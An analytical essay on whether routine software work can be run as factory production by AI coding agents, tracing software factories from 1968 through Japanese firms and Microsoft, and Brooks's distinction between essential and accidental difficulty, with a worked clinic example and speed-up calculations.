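# Routine software work as factory production, and the value of the unique work that remains

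## The two claims and what they disagree about

Much of software development resembles work that somebody has already done. Thousands of programs ask for a password, store an address or send a reminder, and the code for these features differs little from one program to the next. According to ExplainThis' *What Is a Software Factory?* (2026), engineers have tried since at least 1968 to organise such work the way manufacturers organise production. They call the result a software factory, an organisation or automated system that builds software through standard steps, shared tools, reused parts and measured quality. The idea returned in 2026 because companies could now run these factories with coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, run and correct code over many steps with little prompting.

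Opponents of the factory idea reply that a program is worth having because of the small part that no earlier program contains, and that the repeated part was never the real project. The two sides' slogans, "coding is solved" and "code was never the hard part," do little to settle the disagreement, because both could be true.

### From an order to a working program

Courses and companies describe software work as a series of stages, and their lists differ slightly. Aalto University's *Software Development Life Cycle* has six stages. IBM's *What is the software development life cycle (SDLC)?* has seven and counts the reading of code as part of testing. That reading matters enough to the present dispute to deserve its own line:

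- Specifying: the team works out with the customer what the software must do, and writes a specification precise enough to judge the result against.
- Designing: the team decides what parts the software will have and how they will fit together.
- Writing: programmers express the design in code.
- Testing: the team runs the code, in pieces and then whole, to see whether it works as intended.
- Reviewing: someone reads a proposed change to the shared code, known as a pull request, before the team merges it.
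- Releasing: the team installs the software for the customer or puts it online.
- Maintaining: the team fixes faults and adds features for as long as people use the software.

Teams seldom go through these stages once and in order. Aalto University gives the example of a team that builds a rough first version to find out whether it and the client have understood the same thing. A problem found while writing the code can also send everyone back to the specification. A manager who wants a machine to write the code therefore has to ask how much of that work involves making decisions.

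Some code requires very few decisions to write. A login page needs boxes for a name and password, a check against the stored password, and a link for people who have forgotten theirs. A form for patient details has to save, find, change and delete records. A program that sends text reminders has to connect to a phone company's service, identify itself, pass on the number and message in the right format, and try again if the connection fails. Programmers call such code boilerplate. It has to be there, but it involves almost no decisions specific to the project. Domain Language's *DDD Reference* (2015), a handbook on building software around a model of the customer's business, says that programmers spend much of their time on boilerplate that "doesn't really add any meaning or behavior".

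Routine work is any software work that repeats earlier work so closely that people can describe its result in advance. Boilerplate is the plainest example, and others are testing a login page and putting a program online by the usual steps. Unique work is the part that no earlier project supplies, such as deciding what to build, fitting it to its setting or solving a new problem.

Suppose a clinic orders a booking system that would take 1,000 hours to build by hand. Routine work takes 800 of those hours and covers the login page, the patient records, the calendar, the reminders and the tests for all of them. The other 200 hours go into unique work on the clinic's own rules for urgent cases, staff and insurers. The developers must find out whose appointment moves when a feverish infant needs one at ten o'clock, which complaints a nurse may handle if the doctor is late, and which insurer refuses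 to pay unless a referral arrives first. The answers aren't in any earlier project, and the clinic may never have put them into words. These figures are invented and are not an estimate of how much real software work is routine.

### The case for the factory

Loy (2025), in *The rise of industrial software*, describes software as closer to craft than to manufacture for most of its history. It was slow and expensive to make, and the supply of skilled people limited how much could be made. Automation reduces both the cost and the reliance on skilled labour, and moves people into oversight and quality control. Loy presents this change as gradual, since open-source code, cloud computing and no-code tools had been industrialising the trade for years.

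According to ExplainThis, earlier software factories were limited because the ready-made parts no longer fitted whenever a customer's requirements changed, and an engineer had to step in. The clinic's calendar is almost like every other clinic's, but a programmer used to have to handle the small differences. A coding agent can read the existing code, adapt a familiar pattern to it, run the result and correct what fails. Osmani (2026), in *The Factory Model*, describes agents that take a specification and work alone for between thirty minutes and several days, with one developer running dozens of them in parallel. Hall (2026), in *The agentic software factory*, gives people responsibility for intent and design, and agents responsibility for throughput.

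Some writers extend the claim beyond writing code. *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026) describes agents as very good at writing code and mediocre at reviewing, testing, releasing and monitoring it, but explicitly assumes that nothing in the nature of those jobs will keep agents from learning them.

In the boldest version, Fellingham's *Software Factories* expects factories to make software for a single customer at or below the price of subscribing to a standard product, with healthcare among the first fields where this will happen. A clinic today would probably rent a standard booking product and change its habits to fit. On Fellingham's view, cheap routine work would let the clinic afford software built around its own rules. Fellingham supports the forecast with reasoning and one early example, a service that lets people who cannot code produce websites, but gives no cost figures.

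### The case against it

The opposing argument relies on the fact that software can be copied. A tiler who has laid hundreds of floors must still lay the next one, but a programmer who has solved a problem once can reuse the solution for free. The programmer Joel Spolsky concludes on his blog, Joel on Software (2001), that the boring problems in software are already solved, so whatever programmers are working on is new. In Coding Horror's *It's Never Been Built Before*, the programmer Jeff Atwood draws on a passage by Sam Guckenheimer to add that no sensible business pays to build software it can license for less. The projects that win funding are therefore the ones with no predecessor on the market.

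In *What Is Software Design?*, Reeves (1992) had already argued that the compiler, the program that translates code into a form the computer can run, does the building in software, at almost no cost. Everything before that, including coding and testing, is design. This counters a defence that supporters of factories could offer, that even a new design still needs building and that factories do the building. Reeves's evidence is how often programmers redo their work. Even the smallest piece of code is likely to need revision or a complete rewrite during testing, which is normal in design but would be unacceptable in manufacturing. Reeves also describes a project in which two modules turned out to depend on each other's timing. The team discovered this too late to change the boundary between them, and each new fix threatened to break an older one.

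The *DDD Reference*, a handbook, tells teams to find the "core domain", the small set of ideas that makes up the real business asset, and to put their best people there. For the generic parts it suggests considering off-the-shelf products, though it grants that the system cannot function without those parts. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Brooks drew a related distinction between essential difficulty, which lies in the problem and its design, and accidental difficulty, which lies in expressing that design in code. *Specification is the work* applies this distinction to AI. It argues that AI has drastically reduced the work of implementation but barely reduced the work of specification and judgment.

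*"Coding is solved" misses the point* (Mastykarz, 2026) gives the example of a request to add a button in a large organisation. The request raises a series of questions, few of them about code, such as which service owns the function, why nobody has built it before, and what security rules apply.

Spolsky's and Atwood's arguments prove less than they seem to. A project can be new even when most of its parts are not. Nobody sells the exact system the clinic needs, but that system still needs a login page. Copying avoids work only when the copy is exact, so a calendar that differs slightly from existing ones still takes labour to build. Atwood's point about buyers also depends on software being expensive to build. If Fellingham is right about prices, businesses will start to build software they used to buy, and a larger share of new software will repeat what already exists.

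Reeves's argument is harder to answer. Fellingham accepts that all software work used to be design, but replies that AI has now made expressing a design a separate step, something like a production phase. Whether that separation holds depends on how many design decisions come up only while someone is writing the code, like the timing fault between two modules. When an agent meets one, it has to decide something the specification left open. Osmani, who favors the factory model, warns that agents fill such gaps with assumptions, and that the assumptions compound.

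Rašić (2026), in *"Code was never the hard part" is an insult to all programmers*, objects to the counterclaim from another side. Rašić asks why companies paid so much for coding and put candidates through such punishing interviews if it was easy, and why the people who decided what to build didn't earn more than developers if that was the hard part. These are fair questions, and they show that coding was a hard and scarce skill, but not whether the code was what made one product better than another. Mastykarz's explanation, which fits both sides, is that people came to mistake writing code for the whole job because it was for decades among the most expensive parts.

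### Four questions

Much of the confusion comes from treating four questions as one: how much of software work is routine, whether machines can do that part, whether the remaining work determines a project's value, and who will do that remaining work.

Spolsky's reasoning would put the share of software work that is routine near zero, while the factory claim depends on that share being large. This is an empirical question, but neither argument includes a measurement.

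Opinion on whether machines can do the routine part changed quickly. Gradient Institute's *AI in software engineering* contrasts the autocomplete of a couple of years earlier with tools that read a written request, change many files, run the program, read the error messages and repeat until it works. *November Inflection* (2026) places the turning point in November 2025, about when its author, a programmer for almost four decades, stopped writing code by hand. Simon Willison, a software engineer for 27 years, told Rachitsky (2026), in *Coding is solved*, that the job had changed more in the past year than in the rest of his career. Even Mastykarz agrees that turning a well-specified problem into working code is increasingly solved. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, accepts that code has become much cheaper to create but disputes that the resulting code is decent.

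The two sides have surprisingly similar views on value. Loy, who expects industrial production, also expects a flood of cheap, disposable programs, and thinks any lasting gain will come from solving new problems. Fellingham calls the code a commodity. But Fellingham places the value in the patterns and domain knowledge that a factory's owner gathers from successive customers, while the *DDD Reference* places it in the customer's own model. For the clinic, the difference is whether it owns its rules for urgent cases or teaches them to a supplier.

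Whether people or machines will do the remaining work is a separate question from whether that work is valuable, though the counterclaim's supporters sometimes assume that showing its value settles both. The clinic's 200 unique hours could determine the system's entire worth, and a machine could still do that work. *We are all Product Engineers now* holds that nobody can automate the work of finding out what people want. That claim needs its own argument, particularly because the essay expects agents to take over every later stage.

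### Three meanings of "routine"

The answers also shift with the meaning of "routine", a word that people in this dispute use in at least three ways.

It can mean that the same or nearly the same lines of text appear in many programs. Researchers can count this by comparing files, and simple tools can exploit it. The autocomplete tools that Osmani calls the first generation already filled in boilerplate. But unique work also contains repeated text. Even if the rule for urgent cases is peculiar to the clinic, it consists of ordinary lines that compare two times, look up a record and move an entry.

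"Routine" can mean that somebody has done the task before, even if no line of the old code matches the new, as when a programmer rebuilds a login page in a different programming language. The split of the clinic's hours into 800 and 200 uses this meaning. Precedent helps agents. According to *Designing Software for Software Factories*, factories work best where they have existing patterns to match, and setting one up too early on a new project has led to bloated code.

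"Routine" can also mean that results are easy to check, whether or not anyone has produced them before. StrongDM's *Techniques*, from a company that runs its own software factory, recommends separating interactive work from work whose intent is fully specified. Easy checking matters because checking has become the step that takes the most effort. Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, lists among his main points that the bottleneck has moved to testing. Osmani, in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, finds that every step of a factory except review takes almost no effort.

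Four pieces of the clinic's system show how far the meanings come apart.

| Piece of the booking system | Text repeats | Task repeats | Result easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login page | mostly | yes | yes |
| Receptionist's screen for the day | partly | yes | no |
| An insurer's referral rule, with a list of cases and right answers | partly | no | yes |
| Whose appointment moves for an urgent case | partly | no | no |

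Designers have drawn up thousands of screens like the receptionist's, but no automatic test can establish whether this one is bearable to use on a busy Monday morning. Osmani notes that automated checks of what users see still let faults through. By contrast, nobody has written code for the insurer's rule before, but once the clinic has listed twenty bookings and the right answer for each, anyone can check the code against them.

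If "routine" means that somebody has done the task before, none of the 200 hours are routine. If it means that somebody can check the result, an agent can handle the insurer's rule once the list exists, while people still draw up the list and decide whose appointment moves.

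## 1968 to 2004: the first software factories

In 1968 R. W. Bemer of General Electric and M. D. McIlroy of AT&T's Bell Telephone Laboratories both proposed making software by factory methods. Bemer wanted standard tools and good records, while McIlroy wanted a catalogue of ready-made parts. Over the next two decades an American defence contractor and four Japanese computer makers tried one or both ideas. Their attempts are the earliest evidence of how much software work can be done by factory methods.

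### Standard tools and standard parts

Bemer worried about the cost of software. In his May 1969 talk, *Straightening Out Programming Languages*, he estimated that the world's installed computers were worth $24 billion and their programs $36 billion (Bemer, 1969). Programmers also differed widely in how much they produced, and he hoped that standard tools would narrow the gap.

*The Software Factory* (Cusumano, 1992), an encyclopedia entry by a management scholar who wrote a book on these companies, quotes Bemer's definition of a software factory as a programming environment that runs on a computer and under its control. Programmers write, check and use their programs entirely inside it, with its compilers, text editors and accumulated test cases. The factory also measures productivity and quality and keeps financial records, so that managers can estimate the next job from earlier ones. The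 definition does not require programs to share code. General Electric left the computer business in 1970, before much came of the plan.

In October 1968, McIlroy gave a talk on shared code, *Mass Produced Software Components* (McIlroy, 1969), at a NATO conference in Garmisch, Germany. He complained that people who set out to write a compiler ask what table mechanism to build, never what mechanism to use. Bell Laboratories had about 100 general-purpose computers from a dozen manufacturers, and programmers had to write much the same supporting software for each.

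McIlroy knew that copying a finished program is trivial, which is also the basis of Spolsky's argument against factories. "Mass production" in software therefore had to mean making many models of a part instead of many copies. For a routine that computes a sine, customers might want any of ten degrees of precision, two ways of representing numbers, five ranges of input and three levels of protection against bad input, so a full catalogue would have 10 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 300 routines. A company that wrote them one at a time would go broke. McIlroy proposed writing a few general models and generating the rest from them, fixing the customer's choices at the time of sale so that the routine wouldn't be slower or use more memory to support options the customer didn't need. The builder of a larger system could order a part by type and size and spend the time saved on whatever was critical. McIlroy suggested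 starting with a pilot plant, perhaps with government money.

The audience had practical doubts. D'Agapeyeff pointed out that manufacturers had given file handling more attention than any other kind of package, but hardly any major system relied on the standard version alone. For small parts, working out how to fit one into a system could take longer than writing it. Endres thought McIlroy underestimated the trouble of moving parts between different machines. Fraser had worked on a program that generated file-management systems, and it could produce far more variants than anyone could test. Bemer objected that without a standard way to describe data formats, nobody could search a catalogue for the right part. McIlroy answered by proposing, for the time being, a printed catalogue like that of the mail-order shop Sears-Roebuck.

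The computer scientist Alan Perlis joked that specialists in every part of software think all the other parts are simple and easy to standardise, and that only their own is totally variable. The joke is a reason to be careful with testimony on how much software work is unique, because much of that testimony comes from the people who do the work.

### System Development Corporation

System Development Corporation (SDC) was the first American company to open what it called a software factory. It was an offshoot of the Rand Corporation and had written the programs for SAGE, the US air defence system. By the early 1970s SDC was selling large, mostly novel systems at fixed prices and losing money whenever one ran over budget. *System Development Corporation* (Cusumano, 1988) quotes a manager, Jim Skaggs, as saying that the company had been trying to create a "one-time miracle" in three places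 at once. In 1972 the chief executive, George Mueller, set up a team to research the problem. It found that every project partly reinvented the process of building software, managers couldn't gauge a project's progress until testing, requirements kept shifting, most tools helped only with coding, and almost nobody reused anything.

The factory opened in Santa Monica in December 1976 with about 200 programmers. SDC staff stationed with each customer settled the requirements and the overall design and sent a specification to the factory, where one group designed the programs in detail, a second wrote them and a third tested them. At each handover, a group had to deliver something that managers could inspect. All of this work followed a manual of procedures that the team had compiled from whatever had worked on SDC's past projects. John Munson, who ran the factory, considered the manual most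 important, followed by the three-group organisation and then the tools.

About ten projects went through the factory between 1976 and 1978, including systems for weather satellites, air defence and the Los Angeles police. According to Munson and the official company history, all of them finished on time and within budget. Cusumano's 1992 entry repeats the managers' claim for every project except the police system. SDC never published data on any of the projects, so the good results rest on the managers' word. Ronald Atchley, who joined the factory in 1977, said nobody was then keeping accurate statistics on reuse, productivity, schedules or quality.

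In 1978 Munson took a promotion to spread the factory's methods through the company, and new projects soon stopped coming in. Part of the trouble was technical. The factory's tools ran on an IBM mainframe, but SDC often had to work on other makes of computer supplied by government customers. Code was just as hard to reuse, as d'Agapeyeff had expected. At one point the factory was building four systems with unrelated requirements for four kinds of machine. Even though the police system used the same machine as an earlier project for electronic funds transfer, programmers struggled to find useful code they remembered writing, and what they found needed recoding. "It was easier to do it than to go find it," Atchley said in an interview that Cusumano quotes.

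Cusumano puts more weight on the managers. SDC never required anyone to use the factory, and many project managers preferred to keep their own team at the customer's site. Programmers, too, wanted to stay with a project from beginning to end. Munson, who managed the factory, thought this resistance was largely political, but he conceded that people writing code at the lowest level are still deciding what the system has to do. They therefore need to know how a bank or a radar works, and no management method can replace that knowledge. Although his factory separated design from coding, Munson had partly accepted what Reeves would later argue, that coding is itself design.

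An unfamiliar job could leave such a factory without work, as the police system did at SDC. The company's engineers had never worked on that application, and specifying it took at least a year longer than planned. The programmers couldn't build the system without a specification, and few other projects were arriving, so they sat idle.

In air defence, by contrast, software costs fell from one system to the next. Munson gave Cusumano rough figures for systems that did much the same job. SAGE had cost more than $100 million, its successor about $30 million, a system for Spain about $12 million and one for Morocco, which the factory built, about $3.5 million. A later one for Thailand cost almost nothing. The Moroccan system reused the earlier designs with new code, and the Thai one reused nearly all the Moroccan code, because both ran on compatible computers. Munson estimated that design and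 testing each made up about 40% of a system's cost, so reusing a design could save a lot even when programmers had to rewrite all the code. The figures come from one manager's memory, and the factory doesn't account for the whole decline, since most of these systems were built elsewhere. Still, they show how far repetition can lower cost. They also show that a system that costs its maker little can still be valuable to the buyer, since Munson described the Thai contract as a $100 million sale.

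### Hitachi and NEC

Hitachi founded its Software Works in 1969 and was the first company in the world to call a software facility a factory. Japan was short of programmers, customers were complaining about faults, and Hitachi's executives wanted to turn software from a loosely organised service into a product with a predictable cost and quality.

According to Cusumano, Hitachi underestimated how hard it would be to standardise software production. In the early 1970s it set up a system for controlling reusable components, similar to what McIlroy might have wanted, but the system failed because nobody yet knew how to write a reusable module. Hitachi also tried to impose one standard process on all its software, but gave up because operating systems and customers' business programs were too different. By 1975 the business programs had their own standards. Hitachi did not invest heavily in tools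 until the late 1970s, after years of standardising the work itself.

The share of projects that reached the quality inspectors late fell from over 72% in 1970 to 6.9% in 1974, and averaged about 12% over the following decade. The number of faults users reported per computer in the field fell by 87% between 1978 and 1983–84. Sales per employee rose twelvefold between 1969 and 1984, though this figure rises with prices as well as output.

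Hitachi's EAGLE tool stored standard program patterns, matched them to new specifications and generated outlines for programmers to complete. Hitachi's engineers said that 22 patterns, with slight changes, were enough to develop 60% of the application programs customers asked for. The company's own audits found that programmers using EAGLE were 2.2 times as productive. The 60% counts programs that could start from a pattern, which is a looser measure of routine work than the share of code or hours that no longer needed a programmer.

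From 1976, NEC tried to give programmers at its many scattered sites common tools and procedures while leaving each division room to adapt. Surveys of its own projects suggested that differences in programmers' skill and experience affected performance more than anything else. NEC responded with training and with quality circles, a practice borrowed from its manufacturing plants in which small groups of workers meet to solve quality problems. It reported that faults per thousand lines of code fell from 1.37 to 0.41 in one type of communications software and from 0.35 to 0.20 in an operating system for small computers.

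### Toshiba's parts library

Toshiba came closest to McIlroy's proposal. In 1977 it opened a factory at its Fuchu Works, west of Tokyo, to write control software for power stations, steel mills and other industrial plants. The programs were very large, averaging about 4 million lines in the units Toshiba used, and their faults were dangerous because customers wanted plants that could run unattended. They were also similar, since one power station needs most of the same software as another.

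*'Systematic' Versus 'Accidental' Reuse in Japanese Software Factories* (Cusumano, 1991) describes how the factory used this similarity to share code across projects. At the start of a project, analysts drew up a "repeat map", comparing the main subsystems they needed with packages in the factory's libraries. Designers then drew a second map for the smaller modules, marking which ones to reuse, which to alter and which to write. Project managers had already agreed to productivity targets that they couldn't meet without reuse, and the factory reviewed their progress at the end of each phase.

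Filling the library took as much organisation as using it. Programmers had to deposit a quota of reusable modules, and their superiors considered reuse targets when evaluating them. Those who contributed especially useful parts won awards. Reusable code takes longer to write, and no single customer has a reason to pay for the extra time. Committees therefore looked for needs that several customers shared and funded common packages from the plant's budget. A separate department checked each part before engineers catalogued it under a descriptive phrase. The engineers described parts in general terms, so a "slab" or a "roller" in a steel mill became a "moving object". To keep parts understandable, the factory asked for modules of no more than 50 lines, but only about half of new modules met the limit.

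Toshiba measured output in equivalent lines of assembler, a language close to the machine's own instructions. It converted line counts from other languages at fixed rates, so the 3,130 lines for 1985 correspond to roughly 1,000 lines of Fortran, the language its programmers used most. The figures cover everyone on a project, from analysts to testers. The last column is total output multiplied by the share that was not reused.

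| Year | Lines delivered per person per month | Share reused | New lines per person per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1,390 | no record | no record |
| 1979 | 1,988 | 13% | about 1,730 |
| 1981 | 2,443 | 29% | about 1,730 |
| 1983 | 2,763 | 41% | about 1,630 |
| 1985 | 3,130 | 48% | about 1,630 |

Monthly output per person, including reused code, more than doubled between 1976 and 1985, from 1,390 lines to 3,130. How much of that increase was new code is uncertain, because Toshiba's records of reuse begin in 1979. If the reuse rate in 1976 was the same as the 13% recorded in 1979, each person wrote about 1,210 new lines a month in 1976 (1,390 × 0.87) and about 1,630 in 1985 (3,130 × 0.52), a rise of about a third. If Toshiba reused nothing in 1976, the rise was only about 17%.

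All of the increase in new lines per person came before 1979. From 1979 to 1985, total output per person grew by 57% while new lines per person fell by about 6%. Programmers delivered more because they reused more code from the library. Cusumano attributes the dip in new code to the time they spent reading other people's parts and preparing their own for reuse. Something other than the growth in reuse, perhaps the standard tools and procedures, raised output in the factory's first two years.

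Counting lines also overstates the productivity gained from reuse, because a programmer who inserts a 10,000-line package gets credit for all of it. Toshiba's staff also worked an estimated 70 hours of overtime a month. Cusumano recalculates the 1985 figures for a 160-hour month at about 2,200 lines, 1,100 of them new. Over the same period, major faults found after final testing fell from 7–20 per thousand lines to 0.05–0.2. Toshiba's data suggested that reuse was the main reason for the gains in both productivity and quality. This is plausible, since a part that has already run in several power stations has had many of its faults found.

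Toshiba's internal studies also measured how much of a module had to stay unchanged for reuse to save time. Reuse clearly raised productivity only if about 80% of the module could stay unchanged. If only 20% could, programmers were slower than if they had written the code from scratch, and between those two points reuse made no noticeable difference. Hitachi and Fujitsu found much the same. By that measure, adapting one clinic's calendar software for another clinic in the 1980s would have saved almost no time if only two-thirds of it could stay unchanged, however routine the work looked.

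Software was also much less alike across product lines than within one. One package covered the functions common to nuclear power plants and supplied about half of all the software that Toshiba's nuclear department delivered. Across departments, reuse was only about 10% of delivered software. The factory kept the half of its output that was written for a particular plant or customer only for maintenance, and did not consider it reusable. Even so, Toshiba's reuse rate was unusually high. Cusumano cites a 1990 study of 40 Japanese and American systems in which Japanese projects reused 18% of their code on average and American ones under 10%.

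### Where Fujitsu's factory stopped

Fujitsu started its software factory in 1977 with about 100 people, who converted existing programs to run on its new computers. Conversion is routine in nearly every sense, because the old program shows what the new one must do and anyone can compare their results. The factory did well, and Fujitsu added 200 people to write new programs from specifications supplied by its systems engineers.

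As at SDC, the handover worked only for some projects. Many new programs needed close contact with the customer and knowledge of unusual requirements. Some needed confidential information that customers would not let out of their offices. Customers also wanted programmers in parts of Japan far from the factory. And as Fujitsu's tools improved, less experienced programmers in the factory could build a whole system, which made it pointless to split design from coding. Fujitsu kept the factory but let the factory staff take on design when a project required it.

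By the late 1980s the factory handled about 75% of Fujitsu's conversion work and built about 20% of the new applications from the division it belonged to. Most of the remaining work, about 800 small projects a year, went to subsidiaries and subcontractors. Cusumano doesn't say how much of the other 80% of new applications was too unusual for the factory and how much went elsewhere because it was small or far away, so the figures can't be used to estimate how much new software is unique. But the factory did a much larger share of the conversion work, and Fujitsu's managers explained this mostly by what a programmer has to learn from a particular customer.

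Fujitsu's tools could also do the most when the work was familiar. One tool for banking software let people who knew little about programming produce complete programs in half the time that experts normally needed in COBOL, the usual language for business software. Users filled in decision tables describing the bank's operations, and the tool combined these with ready-made subsystems. Fujitsu could build the tool only because it knew in advance what banks wanted.

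Cusumano (1991), in *Shifting Economies*, attributes this pattern to economies of scope, the savings a company makes by producing a range of related products together. While ordinary factories save by making one design in huge numbers, software factories save by sharing designs, parts, tools and experienced people among similar projects, so they need a steady supply of such projects. Japanese companies tended to use special project teams, laboratories or outside firms for entirely new designs. Aaen, Bøtcher and Mathiassen, in their survey *Software Factories*, accept that a long-term effort above the level of single projects is necessary but doubt that software work resembles mass production. They class Toshiba's factory as a "machine bureaucracy", an organisation that makes work simple, repetitive and standardised.

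It is less clear whether the factories made Japanese software more valuable. *Soft Policies and Hard Competition*, a study of the industry, found that Japan had not developed a world-class independent software industry, and partly blamed customers' strong preference for custom programs, which kept the market fragmented. In an interview published by the technology services company TCS, Cusumano said that the Japanese developers were good at quality but lacked a good business model for software, because they were essentially selling hardware. A factory could apparently do the repeated work very well while its owner had little to sell except the computer. This weakens the idea that efficiency alone makes software profitable, but it is little evidence about the factories themselves, whose managers had set out to control costs and faults.

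### Microsoft's factories

By 2004 engineers called the arrangement that had worked in Fuchu a software product line. In a product line, a company plans a family of similar programs together, builds the common parts once, and decides in advance which features may differ. Fujitsu was also still pursuing the older plan. In April 2004 it founded a subsidiary whose work, according to Watanabe and Maruyama's *Software Development Industrialization by Process-Centered Style*, included separating design from manufacture and acting as a "manufacturing factory" for the group.

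The same year, Jack Greenfield and Keith Short of Microsoft, with Steve Cook and Stuart Kent, published a book called *Software Factories*. Their factory was a product line, meaning a family of related products, with its own tools. A company would adapt a general programming environment, such as Microsoft's Visual Studio, to one type of program by adding ready-made code, design patterns and step-by-step guidance. Developers would describe what was different about a particular product, often in a small language made for that type of program, and the tools would generate much of the code around it. The plan combined Bemer's controlled environment with McIlroy's adjustable parts.

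Microsoft followed the book with several factory packages for Visual Studio, including one for web services and one for desktop business programs. Each generated the skeleton of an application and some of its boilerplate, and the developer wrote the code for the customer's own rules. The packages depended on particular versions of Microsoft's tools and frameworks, so Microsoft had to revise them as those changed. It released no new versions after the ones for Visual Studio 2010, but Visual Studio still included the tools for making small special-purpose languages.

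## 1985 to 1995: the objection that design is the hard part

Fred Brooks, Peter Naur and Reeves all thought that factory methods addressed the wrong part of the work. Brooks had managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s and written *The Mythical Man-Month*, a well-known book about running large projects. He argued that no single tool or method would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade, at a time when Toshiba's factory was taking almost half of its code from a library. Naur, a Danish computer scientist, had made a more radical case a year earlier, and Reeves's essay on software design followed in 1992.

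### Essence and accident

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulty is working out the concepts that make up a program: its data, how the data relate, the steps it performs and how its functions call one another. The accidental difficulties come from expressing those concepts in code and fitting the result to a machine. Brooks took the word "accidental" from Aristotle and used it to mean something like "incidental". For example, one of the clinic's insurers might refuse to pay without an earlier referral. Handling that rule is an essential difficulty, because the programmer has to get it right in any language. Keeping track of the computer's memory is an accidental one, and many languages now do it automatically.

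Brooks named four properties that keep the essential part hard: complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility. Software is complex because a larger program has more different parts, while a larger building mostly has more of the same ones. The parts also affect each other, so the number of situations to think through grows much faster than the program. Software has to conform to outside systems that different people designed in different ways. If the clinic deals with five insurers, it may face five claim formats, and redesigning its own program can't reduce them to one. Software changes because people who like a program want it to do more, and because a successful program outlives the machine it first ran on. Software is invisible because it has no shape in space. A client can see on a floor plan that a door is missing, but any one diagram of a program shows only one aspect of it,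 such as the order of the steps or the flow of data.

According to Brooks, the great improvements of the past had removed only accidental difficulties. High-level languages spared programmers from dealing with the machine's registers and bits, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Time-sharing let programmers see the result of a change before they had forgotten what they were thinking. Environments such as Unix gave separate programs common file formats so that they could work together. Each of these gains had a natural limit. For example, once a computer responds in about a tenth of a second, people don't notice further improvement.

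### The ceiling

Brooks's main argument is that eliminating accidental work cannot make the whole job ten times faster unless that work takes up more than nine-tenths of all effort. Luu, who rejects the division into two kinds of difficulty, identifies this in *Against essential and accidental complexity* as a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about the gain from speeding up one part of a task.

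Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a tool makes a share r of it s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − r, and the automated share now takes r/s. The whole job therefore speeds up by

1 / ((1 − r) + r/s)

In the clinic example, routine work is 800 of the 1,000 hours, so r is 0.8. A tool that does this work ten times faster cuts the 800 hours to 80. With the 200 hours of unique work, the project takes 280 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. If the routine work took no time, the project would still take 200 hours, which is five times faster. A tenfold gain would mean finishing in 100 hours, but the unique work alone takes 200.

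| Share of the work automated | Whole job, if that share goes 10 times faster | Whole job, if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 3.6 times faster | 5 times faster |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 95% | 6.9 times faster | 20 times faster |

Any real tool takes some time, so a tenfold gain requires a share above 90%.

The possible gain then depends on how much of the work is accidental. Brooks (1995) reassessed the paper nine years later, in a chapter he added to his book. He put accidental work at about half of the total or less, so eliminating it would at most double productivity. He called this only an opinion, said measurement could in principle settle the matter, and noted that nobody had told him the share was as high as nine-tenths. Bennett (2026), in *Let's talk about LLMs*, recalls an older rule of thumb from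 Brooks that writing code takes only a sixth of the time on a software task. Eliminating that sixth would make the whole job 1.2 times faster. Bennett, who builds database-backed web applications, would be surprised if even a doubling were still available in mature fields. A commenter in a 2026 thread on the forum Hacker News claims that most of the work has been accidental for at least a decade. These are people's impressions of their own jobs, and Perlis's joke about specialists is a good reason to distrust them.

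The clinic's 80% also measures something different from Brooks's half. Brooks counted the effort of expressing a design, while the clinic's 800 hours include designs that earlier projects have already worked out. Deciding how a login page should treat a forgotten password was once an essential difficulty, but somebody solved it long ago. A tool that only writes code faster leaves that design work to the programmer, but a tool can also supply the familiar design along with the code. So even if Brooks was right that accidental work is half the total or less, routine work could still be more than nine-tenths of some projects. He seems to have accepted that design work can be reused, since in 1995 he enthusiastically agreed with the programmer Brad Cox that reusable components attack the essential part of the problem.

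The calculation also assumes that the 200 unique hours stay fixed. If the developers need another 100 hours to check what the agents wrote, the project takes 380 hours and is only 2.6 times faster. If seeing a rough version early helps the clinic settle its rules in half the time, the project takes 180 hours and is 5.6 times faster, which is above the ceiling of five. An AI system that did part of the unique work would also reduce the unique hours. The formula covers only the time needed to build the same system, so it leaves out any gain in quality from spending the saved hours on improving it.

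### What happens to repeated parts

Brooks observed that programs, unlike cars and buildings, do not contain many identical parts, at least above the level of single statements. When programmers notice two similar parts, they make them into one subroutine, a piece of code that other code can call by name. If the clinic's system sends a text message after a booking, a cancellation and a test result, its programmers write one message routine and call it from three places. Programmers therefore remove repetition, whereas a car factory has to make four wheels for every car.

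The same thing happens between programs. Routines that many programs need go into libraries, and programs that many customers need become packages. Brooks considered the growing market for packages the most important long-term trend in software, because selling a program to n customers in effect multiplies its developers' productivity by n. Even a $100,000 package cost only about as much as employing one programmer for a year. By 1995 the consultant Tom DeMarco was telling him that packages had also given companies less reason to reuse their own code, because the reusable parts were mostly generic ones that packages now supplied.

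If libraries and packages absorb whatever repeats, companies should mostly commission custom projects for the part that is unique, as Atwood concluded. But Brooks's account of the market shows that this depends on prices. Studies in the 1950s and 1960s repeatedly found that companies would not use packages for payroll or stock control, because their requirements were too specialised. The same kinds of packages sold widely in the 1980s because hardware had become cheaper, although neither the packages nor the companies' needs had become much more uniform. A company that bought a $2 million computer in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for a payroll program that fitted its procedures. A company that bought a $50,000 office machine could not, so it changed its procedures to fit the package. If Fellingham's forecast of cheap custom software proves right, companies may go back to buying programs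 that fit their procedures.

Boilerplate shows that programmers don't remove all repetition, and Brooks's correspondents gave him several reasons. Reusable code takes more effort to write than code for a single job, about twice as much according to the consultant Ed Yourdon and three times as much by Brooks's own estimate. By that estimate, a part has to serve three projects to make up for the extra effort, so a programmer who foresees only two uses is better off writing it twice. Programmers also have to find the part and learn how to use it. By 1995 some libraries had more than 3,000 parts, many of which needed 10 to 20 settings. Van Snyder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory pointed out that engineers will write a new part whenever they believe finding one would take longer, even if they are wrong. Reuse worked well for mathematical routines, which take a lot of thought per line and have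 standard names that make them easy to look up. A reminder screen takes little thought and differs slightly in every program, so programmers keep rewriting it.

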